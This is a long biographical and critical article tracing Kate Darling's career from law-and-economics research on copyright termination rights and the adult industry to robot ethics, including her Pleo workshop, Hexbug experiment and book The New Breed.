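# Kate Darling's career: from law and economics to robot ethics

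## Legal training and research on copyright, to 2015

Kate Darling is an American-Swiss researcher who began her career studying copyright and now studies how people treat robots. She leads the Robotics, Ethics & Society research team at the RAI Institute, a robotics institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and previously spent about fifteen years at the MIT Media Lab. She trained in law and economics, the study of legal rules through the incentives, costs and benefits they create. In her early papers, she examined the incentive theory of copyright, the view that exclusive rights exist to encourage creative work by letting creators recover their costs. She later moved into robot ethics, the study of the moral, legal and social questions that robots raise, including how people should treat them. Much of that work concerns social robots, which are physical robots designed to interact with people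 through cues such as movement, voice or expression, and anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human feelings, intentions or character to nonhuman things.

Darling studied law and economics at the University of Basel. She graduated from law school with honors, according to her website, and went on to a doctorate of sciences at ETH Zurich. The university catalogued her thesis, *Copyright and new technologies* (2014), as dissertation no. 21700, under the group of the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold and with the American law professor Dan Burk as examiner. Its subtitle, "theoretical and empirical analysis of copyright transfers and content production incentives", fairly describes three articles that she published between 2012 and 2015. Two are theoretical and deal with contracts between authors and publishers, and the third reports interviews with producers who could no longer rely on copyright.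 The printed 2015 article still refers to the 2012 article as "the preceding paper in this doctoral thesis".

### Rights in uses not yet known

A copyright contract can outlast the technology the parties had in mind. A screenwriter who sold all rights in a script before home video existed also sold the video rights, at a price that could hardly have reflected them. Some European legislatures therefore restricted grants of rights in uses that were not yet known. They expected that publishers and studios would otherwise get the money from new media, which they considered unfair to authors.

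In *Contracting About the Future* (2012), Darling asked whether that expectation makes economic sense. She found it plausible that the split the legislatures feared would come about if they did not intervene, because economic conditions often put authors in a poor bargaining position. One objection is that the law need not interfere, since an author can ask for a little more in exchange for a right to future uses if that right has some value.

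She returned to those conditions in *Occupy Copyright* (2015). Many authors compete for contracts from a small number of publishers. Authors generally need income soon, while publishers can wait. A publisher can also cover its failures with its successes across many titles, which a writer with one manuscript cannot do. Such an author has good reason to take a lump sum now and little leverage to contest a clause about media that do not yet exist.

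Whether this justifies a legal restriction depends partly on what copyright is for. Darling notes that lawmakers in Germany and a number of other countries have treated copyright as compensation that society owes the author. American law treats it mainly as an incentive for the public's benefit. A German legislator can therefore defend a rule because it divides the money more fairly, while an American one would ordinarily have to show that it leads to more works or wider access. A restriction can also hinder new releases. If every contributor to a film or an anthology keeps the rights for new media, whoever wants to release the work in a new format has to find them all, and any one of them can refuse. Economists call this a tragedy of the anticommons. The legal scholar Guy Rub, whose work Darling cites, also disputes the premise about bargaining, denying that authors are the weaker party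 in every creative industry.

### The price of a second chance

Since 1978, United States law has let authors reopen deals they have signed. Darling concluded that this probably leaves most authors worse off, even if they often sign bad deals.

She opens with the case of Superman, whom two teenagers came up with in 1933. They eventually sold the exclusive rights for $130. The publisher made millions, and by 1975 both men were reportedly almost penniless. Congress had cases like this in mind when it created the termination right, which lets an author cancel a transfer of copyright, usually after 35 years. For grants that authors have made since 1978, the cancellation must take effect within five years of the 35-year mark, and the author must give between two and ten years' notice. The right does not cover works made for hire, such as those employees produce as part of their jobs.

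Congress also provided that the right holds despite "any agreement to the contrary", because authors could sign away a similar right under the 1909 law. Under that law, copyright ran for 28 years and the author could renew it for another 28, which was supposed to give authors a second chance to sell. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that an author could sign away the renewal in advance, and publishers then routinely asked for it in the first contract.

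Darling's analysis starts with the price a publisher will pay. A publisher that may lose a work after 35 years is buying less than before, and the works it stands to lose are the ones still making money. It has no matching right to recover an advance on a book that failed. So it offers less at the start or signs fewer authors.

The following numbers are not Darling's, but they illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a publisher buys 100 works without knowing which will last. In year 36, one of them will earn $1 million and the other 99 will earn nothing. At a discount rate of 7% a year, that $1 million is worth $1,000,000 ÷ 1.07³⁶ today, or about $87,500, which adds about $875 to what the publisher can afford to pay for each work. Once authors can terminate, the hit's author will take the $1 million, so every advance falls by about $875. All 100 authors lose that amount, and only the hit's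 author gets anything back, collecting $1 million 36 years later.

A termination right leaves the economists' total unchanged but moves money from the many unsuccessful artists to the one who succeeds. Darling borrows a comparison from the law professors Kal Raustiala and Christopher Sprigman, who likened this transfer to a regressive tax. The right also shifts risk back to artists, who are least able to bear it. Publishers exist in part because they can pool the risk of failure, and a termination right undoes some of that pooling.

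One possible defense within the incentive theory is that a small chance of a fortune may draw more people into writing and music than a slightly larger advance would. Darling takes this "superstar effect" seriously but lists reasons to doubt it here. She gives the example of a choice between $120 and a 1% chance of $11,000. The gamble has an expected value of $110, so even an author who is indifferent to risk would take the $120. Most people are averse to risk where their basic income is at stake, and would give up the certain $120 only for a gamble with a much higher expected value.

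Delay makes matters worse. In the illustration above, if the author discounts the future at 12% a year and the publisher at 7%, the author has paid $875 for a 1% chance of $1 million in year 36, which the author values at only about $170. Many authors will be dead by then. The right then passes to a spouse, children and grandchildren in an order the statute sets, even if the author would have chosen different heirs.

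Darling's other main objection is that letting authors reclaim their rights discourages publishers from investing in works they have bought. Publishers edit a work, advertise it and look for new formats, and most of that spending is worthless to them if they lose the rights. An author who can take back the rights in year 35 can therefore demand nearly all the remaining profit, which economists call hold-up. A publisher that expects this has reason to spend less, or to wait until the risk has passed. Darling again cites the Superman case, in which, as she reads it, a court considering the heirs' claims pressed the studio to begin work on another film.

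She also cites evidence against her own position. In a laboratory experiment by Christoph Engel and Michael Kurschilgen, participants bargained over a good whose later value was highly uncertain. In one version the price was final, while in the other they could renegotiate, and if that failed a third party set an appropriate price. Initial prices fell in the second version, as the theory predicts, but participants struck more deals, apparently because buyers and sellers care about fairness and will refuse a bargain that may turn out lopsided. This result is a real problem for the claim that termination rights shrink the market, though the comparison is loose. The experimenters modeled their game on a German rule that entitles the author of a bestseller to a reasonable share of the profits, whereas an American author has the blunter power to withdraw the work altogether after 35 years.

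Darling concluded that the law neither fits the incentive theory nor helps poor authors, and that the logical step would be to abolish it. Because she thought Congress unlikely to act, she advised courts to read the right narrowly, for instance by accepting some agreements in which the parties cancel an old grant and sign a new one. She conceded that nobody could measure the costs and benefits conclusively.

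In *How Big is Copyright's Second Bite?*, Buccafusco, Lutes and Tu (2026) assembled all of the more than 150,000 termination notices from 1978 to 2021. They found that authors and heirs had terminated only a small percentage of the eligible transfers, and that most terminations involved highly successful authors, who became richer still. This bears out Darling's prediction about who would gain, but it doesn't settle her prediction about who would pay, because a count of notices doesn't show whether publishers had cut their advances decades earlier.

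The low rate of use suggests that the cuts may have been small. If only one in ten entitled authors terminated, the loss on each advance in the illustration would shrink from $875 to less than $90, and the threat of hold-up would also shrink. Darling had allowed for low use. She observed that people often fail to use a right that requires them to act, and this one requires them to track dates and follow a complicated procedure. Buccafusco, Lutes and Tu also draw a different lesson for policy. They would keep a way for rights to return to authors and aim it at companies that license works and then leave them unused.

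### An industry that could not enforce its copyrights

The termination papers assume that a copyright is valuable to its holder. For the empirical part of her research, Darling studied online adult entertainment in the United States, an industry where that had become doubtful. It resembled film and music closely enough to be informative, and it was far larger than the close-knit groups of creators that other scholars had studied. She published the results as *What Drives IP without IP?* (2014). IP stands for intellectual property, the legal rights over creations of the mind, chiefly copyright, patents and trademarks. A revised version, *Internet Pornography without Intellectual Property*, later appeared as a book chapter.

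Darling held two sets of interviews between January and April 2012, according to the entry *Darling (2014)* in Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue of empirical research on copyright. The first set was with lawyers, journalists and people who had worked with adult entertainment companies, and the second with 21 producers. She wanted to know whether enforcement had really become too difficult to be worthwhile and, if so, how anyone was still recovering the cost of production.

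To sue a file sharer, a company has to file against an unknown "John Doe" and persuade a judge to order the internet provider to identify the account holder. This costs too much for a single small infringement, so companies bundled many defendants into one case and offered each a settlement. Judges grew hostile to both practices. People who had shared nothing might still pay to keep their viewing habits out of court, and the account holder is not necessarily the person who used the account. Only eight American producers had taken legal action against file sharers at the time. Those Darling interviewed did collect some money, but none thought that lawsuits alone could cover their costs.

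Most producers worried more about "tube sites", video platforms modeled on YouTube where anonymous users upload clips for anyone to watch. These became popular after 2006. American law protects such a site from liability for its users' uploads as long as it removes a video promptly when the owner complains. Removal took a day or two, by which time a clip might have had millions of views, and another account could soon post it again. Producers compared getting clips removed to "whack-a-mole". Fraud also hurt the industry. Early adult websites had often charged customers' credit cards without permission or made subscriptions almost impossible to cancel, and one producer thought this had done more damage than copying.

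The remaining producers had moved toward things that are hard to copy. Some sold convenience through a well-organized site, reliable streaming to any device, or a narrow specialty that was tedious to search for elsewhere. The larger shift was toward live and interactive experiences, above all webcam shows. A viewer can record a session but can't interact with the recording. "You can steal the feed, but you can't steal the experience," one interviewee said. The operator of a webcam site told Darling about a customer who spent hours every week playing chess with a performer.

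Producers kept making ordinary films and photographs because these now served as advertising. Playboy had tried this in the 1990s, when it put its logo on images that it knew people would copy and paid websites $25 or more for each subscriber they sent. By 2012 producers were placing their own branded clips on the tube sites. Darling explains the economics by comparison with coffee. If beans became free, people would still pay for someone to brew a cup and for a pleasant place to drink it, so the café would have a reason to keep supplying beans. Several producers were less positive. They said they gave content away because competitors did, and some suspected that everyone would be better off if nobody did.

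A study of this size can show that such strategies exist and how the people who use them explain them, but not how common they are, how much money they bring in, or how many films went unmade. Darling and her interviewees believed that production had fallen, but she had no measure of it. Interviews with working producers also leave out the companies that had already failed. The cause of the shift is uncertain too, since one producer argued that the industry had always moved toward more immersive formats and would have done so without piracy.

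The result would not carry over easily to other industries. By Darling's figures, the most expensive adult film ever made had cost about $1 million, compared with $317 million for one of the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films. A business with cheap and largely interchangeable products can survive the loss of exclusive rights much more easily than a Hollywood studio. Darling therefore refused to conclude that copyright should be abolished. She argued that the standard theory leaves out incentives that sustain some production, and that lawmakers should weigh them. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, praised the article on similar grounds and singled out the turn to live interaction and gaming as a surprising discovery.

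The industry has since gone further in the direction her interviewees described. In *The OnlyFans Economy*, Joralemon (2026) examines a platform where subscribers pay individual creators, most famously for adult content. In 2024, OnlyFans had revenue of $7.22 billion and paid creators more than $5.8 billion, even as AI-generated pornography flooded the internet. Joralemon thinks this is because customers pay to know they are dealing with a particular, verified person. Darling's webcam operators would have recognized the point. However, they told her that performers did better when they were not famous, while Joralemon thinks the new market favors people who already have a name.

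Joralemon agrees that copyright no longer works mainly as an inducement to create, but he departs from the picture of 2012 by arguing that enforcement has become more valuable than ever, as a "border patrol" that removes stolen copies. He cites estimates that 50 to 70 percent of paid OnlyFans content is stolen or shared without permission, and monitoring services that charge creators between $150 and $500 a month. One creator called the work an endless game of Whac-a-Mole, as Darling's producers had, but creators now pay others to do it.

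Barnett (2025) poses a stronger challenge in *The Free Content Illusion*, arguing that exclusive rights remain essential to financing creative work online. In his account, streaming services restored income to the creators of music, video and books because they combined copyright with contracts and technical barriers, and the news business suffered where it failed to do the same. Darling had mentioned film streaming as a sign that entertainment was moving from products to services. She and Barnett differ on whether a service could charge for its catalogue if anyone could lawfully offer the same one. Her interviews do not resolve this question, because the adult industry still had copyright protection, although it benefited little from it.

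### *Creativity without Law* and the Banner award

Darling's chapter on the adult industry appeared in *Creativity without Law* (2017), a collection she edited with the law professor Aaron Perzanowski. Other contributors wrote about French chefs, cocktail makers, physicians, tattoo artists, graffiti writers, roller derby players and Nigerian filmmakers. Some of these groups work in fields that intellectual property law barely covers. Recipes, for example, get little protection, and leading French chefs rely on rules about copying that they enforce among themselves. Tattoo artists could claim copyright in their designs but rarely do.

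*Introduction*, the opening chapter by Perzanowski and Darling, describes law as one of four ways to regulate behavior, along with social norms, markets and what they call architecture, the physical or technical setting in which people act. The scheme is familiar from the work of Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor with whom Darling had taught a course on robot ethics. To discourage phone use in cinemas, for example, a legislature could ban it, a cinema could block the signal or charge more for seats where phones are allowed, and other members of the audience could glare. Perzanowski and Darling argue that intellectual property policy has concentrated on law and neglected the other three. They do not claim that norms or clever business models produce the right amount of creative work, but they note that nobody has proved that strong legal protection does either. They add that the right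 amount depends in part on how many films or inventions a society wants.

The American Bar Association gave Darling its Mark T. Banner award in 2017. The award goes to people who have had a significant impact on intellectual property law through legislation, the courts, teaching or scholarship, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Don Martens of that firm and the federal judge Lucy Koh also received it that year. By then, Darling had advised the director of the MIT Media Lab on intellectual property policy. The association's *Past Award Recipients* lists her as a research specialist at the Media Lab, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Center and a "Robot Ethics Expert".

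## The move to robot ethics, about 2010 to 2015

Darling began working on robots while she was still writing about copyright. In 2011 she joined the MIT Media Lab as a research specialist on intellectual property, according to Larcom and Camuz's 2013 interview with her, *Meet members of the 2013-2014 Berkman Community*. Also in 2011, she and Lawrence Lessig taught a course called "Robot Rights" at Harvard Law School. io9's 2012 article *Should we extend legal rights to social robots?* gives that date. Published descriptions of the course give little more than its title and its subject, robot ethics.

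Sources from the time show that Darling taught the course and started her Media Lab job before she received her doctorate in 2014. Some later summaries of her career put the course after the doctorate, and an InsideHook profile does the same with the job. Darling discussed the course in March 2013, while still a doctoral candidate, on the Robohub podcast *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013). According to her website, she began to work on law and robotics after teaching it.

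Two fellowships gave her more time for the new subject. The Berkman Center, Harvard's research center on the internet and society (now the Berkman Klein Center), appointed her for 2013–2014 to study the ethical, privacy and liability issues of increasingly autonomous and social machines. She was also a visiting fellow at Yale's Information Society Project. Her biographies do not date the Yale fellowship, but Robohub's *Kate Darling*, written after she earned her doctorate, lists it as current.

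Her explanations for the change of subject vary a little. At a Berkman talk in November 2013, she said that her ideas about robots were largely unconnected to the copyright dissertation she was about to defend. Zuckerman (2013) reported in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics* that her simple answer to why she worked on them was "Nobody else is". In a later interview, she told the physicist and podcast host Sean Carroll that she had always been interested in how systems shape human behavior, and that this had drawn her to law, then economics, then technology. Both accounts may be true, but the later one makes her career sound more continuous than she did at the time.

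She also traces her interest to the Pleo, a toy robot baby dinosaur that came out in 2007. It has touch sensors and a tilt sensor, and it whimpers when someone holds it upside down. Darling used to have friends pick hers up by the tail. One friend held it up for so long that she became uncomfortable, asked him to put it down, and then petted it until it stopped crying. She told Carroll she was struck that she knew exactly how the robot worked and still felt compelled to be kind to it. She recalled being a law student at the time, which would mean 2008 or earlier, but in *Do we love robots more than animals?* (2022) she said she had bought it thirteen years before, or about 2009. Either way, she owned the Pleo before she came to MIT.

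### The case for protecting robots that cannot feel

Darling presented her first paper on the subject in April 2012 at We Robot, a new conference on robotics law and policy at the University of Miami. The program, which Calo reproduces in *Social Issues in Robotics*, lists it as "Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots". By September she had replaced "rights" with "protection", and the paper later appeared under the new title in the collection *Robot Law* (2016). The new word suits the argument better, because a law can protect a thing for people's sake without giving it rights, as laws protect historic buildings.

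In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), Darling asked whether people's feelings for robots could lead to limited protections like those in animal abuse laws. She set aside robots with humanlike minds. In her abstract, which the blog post *Silicon Rights* (2012) quotes, she dismissed legal debate about such machines as premature and described her analysis as descriptive, a basis for normative discussion. She explained her reasoning to general readers in a September 2012 *IEEE Spectrum* article.

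"Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots" starts from the empirical claim that people respond to some robots as if they were alive, even when they know better. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, reported moving it out of the room before they undressed. Students at the Media Lab put up a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot face that simulated emotions, because it distracted them. When the US military tested a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time, the colonel in charge stopped the exercise because he found it inhumane. Darling also drew on the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who distinguishes robots from dolls. A child chooses to pretend that a doll needs comfort, but may respond less voluntarily to a robot that demands attention.

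Much of this evidence is anecdotal, but controlled research was consistent with it. Darling described to Carroll an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favorably when they answered on that computer than on a different one.

Darling also inferred from the history of law that animal protection follows human attachment more closely than it follows any consistent test of what animals can feel. Many Americans object to killing horses for meat but eat beef, although no biological difference between the animals justifies this. Early campaigns to save the whales attracted little interest until the public heard recordings of whale song. If she is right, a society that grows attached to robots may want to protect them too.

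These examples suggest that affection influences which animals the law protects. But horses, cows and whales can all suffer, so they don't show whether affection would be enough to win legal protection for something that cannot suffer. Darling expected this reply, and accepted that many people would draw the line at suffering and that others would object to basing law on sentiment at all.

She therefore added what is now known as the indirect argument for protecting robots, that abuse of robots should be limited because of its effect on people, whether or not robots can feel. Immanuel Kant had argued similarly that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward other people. Darling's example is a parent who stops a toddler from kicking a robotic pet, both to save an expensive toy and to keep the child from learning to kick cats or other children. The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in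 *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, attributes this kind of reasoning to several technology ethicists, who think it holds even if robots never acquire moral status of their own.

Whether cruelty to a lifelike machine hardens people is also an empirical question, and Darling had no direct evidence on it. In her Berkman talk she pointed out that some American states look into possible child abuse when a household is reported for animal abuse, which treats cruelty to animals as a warning sign. But a ban on robot abuse would prevent cruelty to people only if the abuse helped cause that cruelty. If the abuse only reveals an existing tendency, a ban would remove the warning sign and leave the tendency in place. In another of her examples, the harm is immediate and does not depend on how the abuse affects the abusers' character. A small child may be distressed to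 see older children "torture" a robot like the one at home.

The final step, from these claims to a law, requires a value judgment, which Darling treated cautiously. Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as mistreatment and define a social robot. She suggested defining it as an embodied object with some autonomous behavior that is specifically designed to interact socially with humans. This would exclude the mine-clearing robot, which was not designed to be social, but might still cover too much. Any such law would also restrict what owners may do with their property and could discourage investment in research, a concern with incentives that runs through her copyright papers. She concluded that the question was "by no means simple" but that it was time to start thinking about it.

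Her audience at Berkman asked how far her argument extended. Andy Sellars of the Digital Media Law Project said he could not see how to reason from the Pleo to his dog, and asked whether people should worry as much about the torture of stuffed animals. Darling cited Turkle's evidence that children distinguish stuffed animals from robots. Jessa Lingel of Microsoft Research asked whether the same reasoning would require good working conditions for robots, since people who mistreat robot laborers might come to mistreat human ones. Darling answered that rights should follow needs, and that there was no evidence that robots mind long hours. That answer is hard to reconcile with the indirect argument, which objects to kicking a robot even though the robot does not mind.

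Tim Davies, another Berkman fellow, described the position as virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses, whereas law usually deals with consequences. He suggested that Darling look instead at how the law already treats simulated harm, such as simulated images of child abuse. She was willing to judge character. A woman had once asked Darling whether having no qualms about torturing a robot made her a bad person. According to Zuckerman, Darling said yes, though nothing she had presented by then could support so firm an answer.

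### Five dinosaurs and a hatchet

In early 2013 Darling and her friend Hannes Gassert ran a workshop at Lift, an innovation conference for designers, technologists and others. As she described it to Carroll, about 30 people formed five teams, and each team got a Pleo robot dinosaur. They named the robots, played with them and made them hats out of pipe cleaners for a fashion contest. After 45 minutes the organizers produced a hammer and a hatchet and told the teams to torture and kill the dinosaurs.

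The organizers had expected participants to split and planned to escalate the violence to see how many changed sides, but everybody refused at the start. They then offered each team the chance to save its own robot by hitting another team's, and nobody could do that either. Finally, they threatened to destroy all the robots unless someone took the hatchet to one of them. One man did so while others winced and looked away. A moment of silence followed, which Darling called half serious and half joking. Zuckerman, who heard the story in Darling's talk, gives different details, describing six robots and an audience of legal scholars.

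As Darling told Carroll, the workshop was "Not science". It had no comparison group of people who had not named or dressed their robots. Participants watched one another refuse, which makes refusal easier, and the organizers changed the rules as they went. Some participants may simply have disliked smashing an expensive toy, or may have been playing along with the theater. The workshop did show how strongly a group of adults could react under these conditions, and it gave Darling a question she could test properly.

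### Striking the Hexbug

Darling ran that test at the Media Lab with Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal, the roboticist who had built Kismet. They asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect, and reported the results in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015). They chose a real object because people may respond differently to a robot in front of them than to one on a screen. An earlier study had found that people's empathy was related to their reactions to videos of robot "torture".

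Each participant first watched a Hexbug, which either moved or stayed still. One group then read a short text that introduced the toy as "Frank", who was friendly and easily distracted, had lived at the lab for a few months and liked the color red. A second group read a history that gave the toy no name or personality and called it an "object" that had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. A third group read nothing. Combining the two movement options with the three story options gave six conditions, with 16 to 18 people in each. The experimenter then fixed the Hexbug in place with a hidden magnet, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike it.

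The researchers timed how long participants took to strike after the instruction ended. They treated anyone who refused as having waited one second longer than the slowest person who complied. Participants then completed three parts of a standard empathy questionnaire, which measured how readily they identify with fictional characters, their compassion for others (empathic concern), and their own distress at seeing someone else in trouble.

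People hesitated longer when the toy came with a story. The average was 5.4 seconds for Frank and 6.1 seconds for the object with a history, compared with 3.5 seconds for a toy without a story. This is an effect of framing, which means presenting a robot through a name, story or description that changes how people respond to it. Movement, which the researchers had also expected to increase hesitation, made no significant difference overall. Stories had a clear effect only when the toy was still:

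| | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Hexbug | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |
| Still Hexbug | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |

Darling and colleagues offered two possible reasons. Some participants disliked insects, so a scuttling toy may have put them off while it charmed others. The toy's simple movements may also have disappointed people who had just read about a lively character.

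Participants who scored above the median for empathic concern also hesitated longer, waiting 6.4 seconds on average compared with 3.6 seconds for the rest. The other two scales showed no significant difference. The link with empathic concern helps with a problem in earlier research, where people might have hesitated only because a robot looked valuable, since compassionate people would not obviously worry more about breaking something expensive. Among those who saw a still Hexbug, empathic concern was correlated with longer hesitation if there was a story (0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and had almost no relation to it if there was none (−0.12). One participant reported feeling sympathy for Frank because they had both been at the lab for only a few months.

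The statistical support is uneven. The overall comparisons between each story and no story just passed the usual 5% threshold on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have given probabilities of about 9%. The larger effect for the still toy is better supported because it survived a correction for multiple comparisons, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the data. The finding that stories affect compassionate people more is based on about 50 participants, those in the conditions where stories had the greatest effect. The group without a story read nothing, so a dull text about the toy's batteries would have made a better comparison.

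Darling described the results more boldly in public. She told Lalji (2015), in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that people with high empathy "responded hugely to the framing" and cared little about the toy as a mere object. The correlation was moderate, at 0.37. She was more careful with Carroll, calling the research very preliminary.

The experiment strengthens the claim in her legal argument that people respond emotionally to robots, even to a toy the size of a beetle. It also offers some support for the idea that how people treat a robot is related to their empathy. It does not test whether that treatment changes them. The researchers measured empathy as a stable trait and did not follow participants to see whether those who struck the robot with the mallet were less kind afterward.

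### Later evidence and the question of human welfare

A decade later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, tested whether a robot's appearance affects how people react to its abuse. They showed each of 201 people one of three videos of about 35 seconds. In the first, a person broke the legs off a spiderlike robot. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a robot made by Unitree. Participants reported more anger over the two-legged robot (4.19 on the researchers' scale) and the Unitree robot (4.12) than over the spider (3.04). Software that analyzed their faces through a webcam detected the most anger over the two-legged robot, which viewers had also found the eeriest.

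Their written comments closely resembled Darling's 2012 argument. Comments on the spider often treated the abuse as a property matter, and one participant wrote that robots already have protection: "It's called 'property law'." For the other two robots, people more often condemned the abusers' character, and some compared the abuse to animal cruelty. One participant objected that nobody would protect a toaster, and that a toaster that looks human is still a toaster.

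The videos differed in what people did to the robots as well as in how the robots looked, which seriously weakens the comparison. Verbal taunts might provoke anger whatever their target. The paper also describes the Unitree robot as humanoid in one place and four-legged in another, so it is hard to know what the viewers were responding to. Although Yang and colleagues write of "protective responses", they measured anger, guilt and opinions, and gave nobody a chance to protect a robot.

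The study is relevant to Darling's prediction that some people would come to want legal protection for robots. Several participants wanted it, and several reasoned, as she had, that someone who mistreats a robot would probably mistreat people. Public opinion of this kind may matter to a legislature, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk object to the whole debate over robot rights. They see robots as artifacts through which people act, which cannot have rights or be denied them. They argue that the debate draws attention away from urgent harms to people, such as biased systems, the exploitation of workers who keep those systems running, and the loss of privacy. These harms fall most heavily on people with the least power.

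Darling can accept much of this. She does not think that present robots deserve anything for their own sake, and she told Carroll that rights for conscious robots were a fun topic for a bar but not a practical one. The indirect argument is already based on human welfare. She also considered the other harms. Her Berkman project covered privacy and liability, and she suggested in her 2013 talk that discussing robots could open up the difficult issues raised by National Security Agency surveillance.

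The part of the objection about priorities is harder for Darling to answer. She conceded to Carroll that people may empathize with robots they see themselves in while dehumanizing other people. She replied that emotion is what makes people care at all, and that a purely rational person could too easily feel nothing. Her reply assumes that kindness to robots spreads to people, or at least does not take needed concern away from them. Neither the 2015 experiment nor the 2025 study measured that. Even if kindness does spread, a law against kicking a robot dog would have to be a better use of a legislature's time than, for example, a limit on what the dog's camera may record in its owner's home. Darling did not make that comparison in 2012.

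## The MIT Media Lab and "The New Breed", 2016 to 2023

At the Media Lab, Darling advised the director on intellectual property policy and studied people and robots in the Personal Robots group. The advisory role followed from her doctorate and drew far less attention than her robot research. It seems to have ended between 2021 and 2023, since a Computer History Museum biography that mentions her 2021 book still described her as the director's adviser, and MIT Technology Review called her a former adviser in 2023.

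### Intellectual property policy and the law clinic

Little of Darling's advice is public. In March 2016, the lab's director, Joi Ito, began allowing students to release their software under free and open-source licenses without asking first. Such licenses let anyone use, study and change the code. Students had previously needed approval from a committee, which always gave it, according to Boing Boing's *MIT Media Lab will default to permitting student code to be free/open* (2016). Ito argued that the lab could often achieve more by sharing its work. Darling advised him on this subject, but there is no public evidence that she shaped the decision.

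There is better evidence that she helped set up a law clinic for students. In the fall of 2013, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed an MIT student, Jeremy Rubin, over Tidbit, a hackathon project. MIT's lawyers, who represent the university, declined to take his case but put him in touch with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. His challenge to the subpoena failed, and the case ended in a settlement in May 2015. Hal Abelson, Ethan Zuckerman and Nathan Matias of MIT wrote an open letter asking the university to take a stronger stand. They said the subpoena had a chilling effect on their own work.

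Zuckerman told MIT's student newspaper that the letter had led to a series of classes called "Hackers, know your rights" and a 2015 meeting on legal threats to research, and eventually to the clinic. Darling worked on the classes with Andy Sellars, according to The Tech's *High in demand, BU Law clinics continue in fall* (2016). Sellars, the lawyer who had asked her about stuffed animals at her Berkman talk, became director of the clinic, which Boston University's law school opened in September 2016. According to Darling's website, she helped establish the clinic, and according to her MIT profile, she had served since then on the board overseeing it and an older clinic for student ventures.

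Law students at the clinic, supervised by faculty, advise MIT and Boston University students whose projects raise legal questions. They prefer to advise at the design stage but can also represent a student who is already in trouble. They represent only the student, never MIT, so they can provide the help that Rubin had lacked. Boston University's *Technology & Cyberlaw Clinic Serves BU and MIT Students* describes Sellars teaching the case of MIT students who had found a way to rewrite the value stored on a Boston subway ticket and advertised their conference talk about it with the line "Want free subway rides for life?"

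Zuckerman defended the clinic by saying that students who work in legal gray areas without a lawyer tend to back away from their ideas. Darling had studied a related question about incentives in her copyright papers, which was whether legal rights encourage people to produce new work. The clinic dealt with law that might discourage them from doing so.

In August 2019, when the Media Lab was under scrutiny for taking money from the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Darling wrote an opinion piece for the *Guardian* about his influence on science. "There's a fine line between changing from within and being complicit," she wrote. According to Haywood's *Where do you draw the line?*, she was referring to her own relationships with the Media Lab and the literary agency Brockman.

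### When to treat a robot as a character

In these years, Darling followed up the Hexbug experiment by asking when designers should give a robot a name and a story, if doing so changes how people treat it. She proposed an answer in *Who's Johnny?*, which she presented at We Robot in 2015 and published in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* in 2017.

Some robots work only if people bond with them. Darling would encourage people to see a character in robots meant for companionship, education, motivation or therapy. With other robots, such as those for bomb disposal, search and rescue, and medical operations, a bond ranges from inefficient to dangerous. Armies buy bomb-disposal robots so that explosions destroy machines instead of soldiers, but a soldier who grows fond of a robot may hesitate to send it in or may take risks to get it back. Darling later wrote about a soldier who sprinted under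 gunfire to rescue a fallen robot. Ings (2021) singled out this story in *The best books of 2021*, published in *New Scientist*.

Darling liked framing as a tool because the alternatives are hard to adjust. Lifelike movement also affects people, but engineers usually have to design a robot's movement around getting from place to place. Naming a robot takes almost no effort. A hospital could introduce its therapy robot as a character, and an army could give its robots serial numbers. She told Lalji that the law might make the same distinction, with different legal structures for robots that people treat as more than tools.

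The evidence that framing can encourage attachment is better than the evidence that framing can prevent it. In the Hexbug experiment, people who read an impersonal history that called the toy an "object" hesitated at least as long as those who read about Frank. Soldiers have also become attached to bomb-disposal robots that neither look human nor act on their own. They supplied the framing themselves, so identifying the robots by serial number would probably not have prevented the attachment. Marinetto (2021), in a review of *The New Breed*, mentions a unit that gave its robots three Purple Hearts and the honorary title of staff sergeant.

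Giving a machine a character can also make people like it less. Darling used Microsoft's animated paper clip as an example in her magazine column *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*. People have social expectations of a character, and one that doesn't meet them can provoke more hostility than a plain tool doing the same job. She thought developers made such characters when they focused on the technology and forgot the user. She noted that some roboticists had begun to work with film animators.

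Privacy is a harder problem, because it arises with the robots that Darling wants people to bond with. The Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* describes a worry that people might tell a robot that seems partly human things they would not type into an ordinary device. Darling was concerned that companies or governments could use people's attachment to robots to manipulate them, and she thought the risk extended beyond vulnerable people. Framing cannot separate the good cases from the bad ones here, because the story that makes a therapy robot effective also makes it good at collecting secrets. Consent is also a weak safeguard if the user's affection for the robot influences the decision. The remaining option is to limit what information companies may collect and how they may use it.

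### Animals as the comparison

Darling brought these themes together in *The New Breed* (2021), a book for general readers. It opens with her 2017 visit to an Audi factory in Ingolstadt, Germany, where robotic arms had worked in cages for years. Audi had invited her because robots were about to start working among people, and the public expected them to replace people. Darling thinks this expectation comes from comparing robots with humans. She proposes comparing them with animals, which also sense, decide and act on their own, and which people have used for thousands of years without mistaking them for substitute humans.

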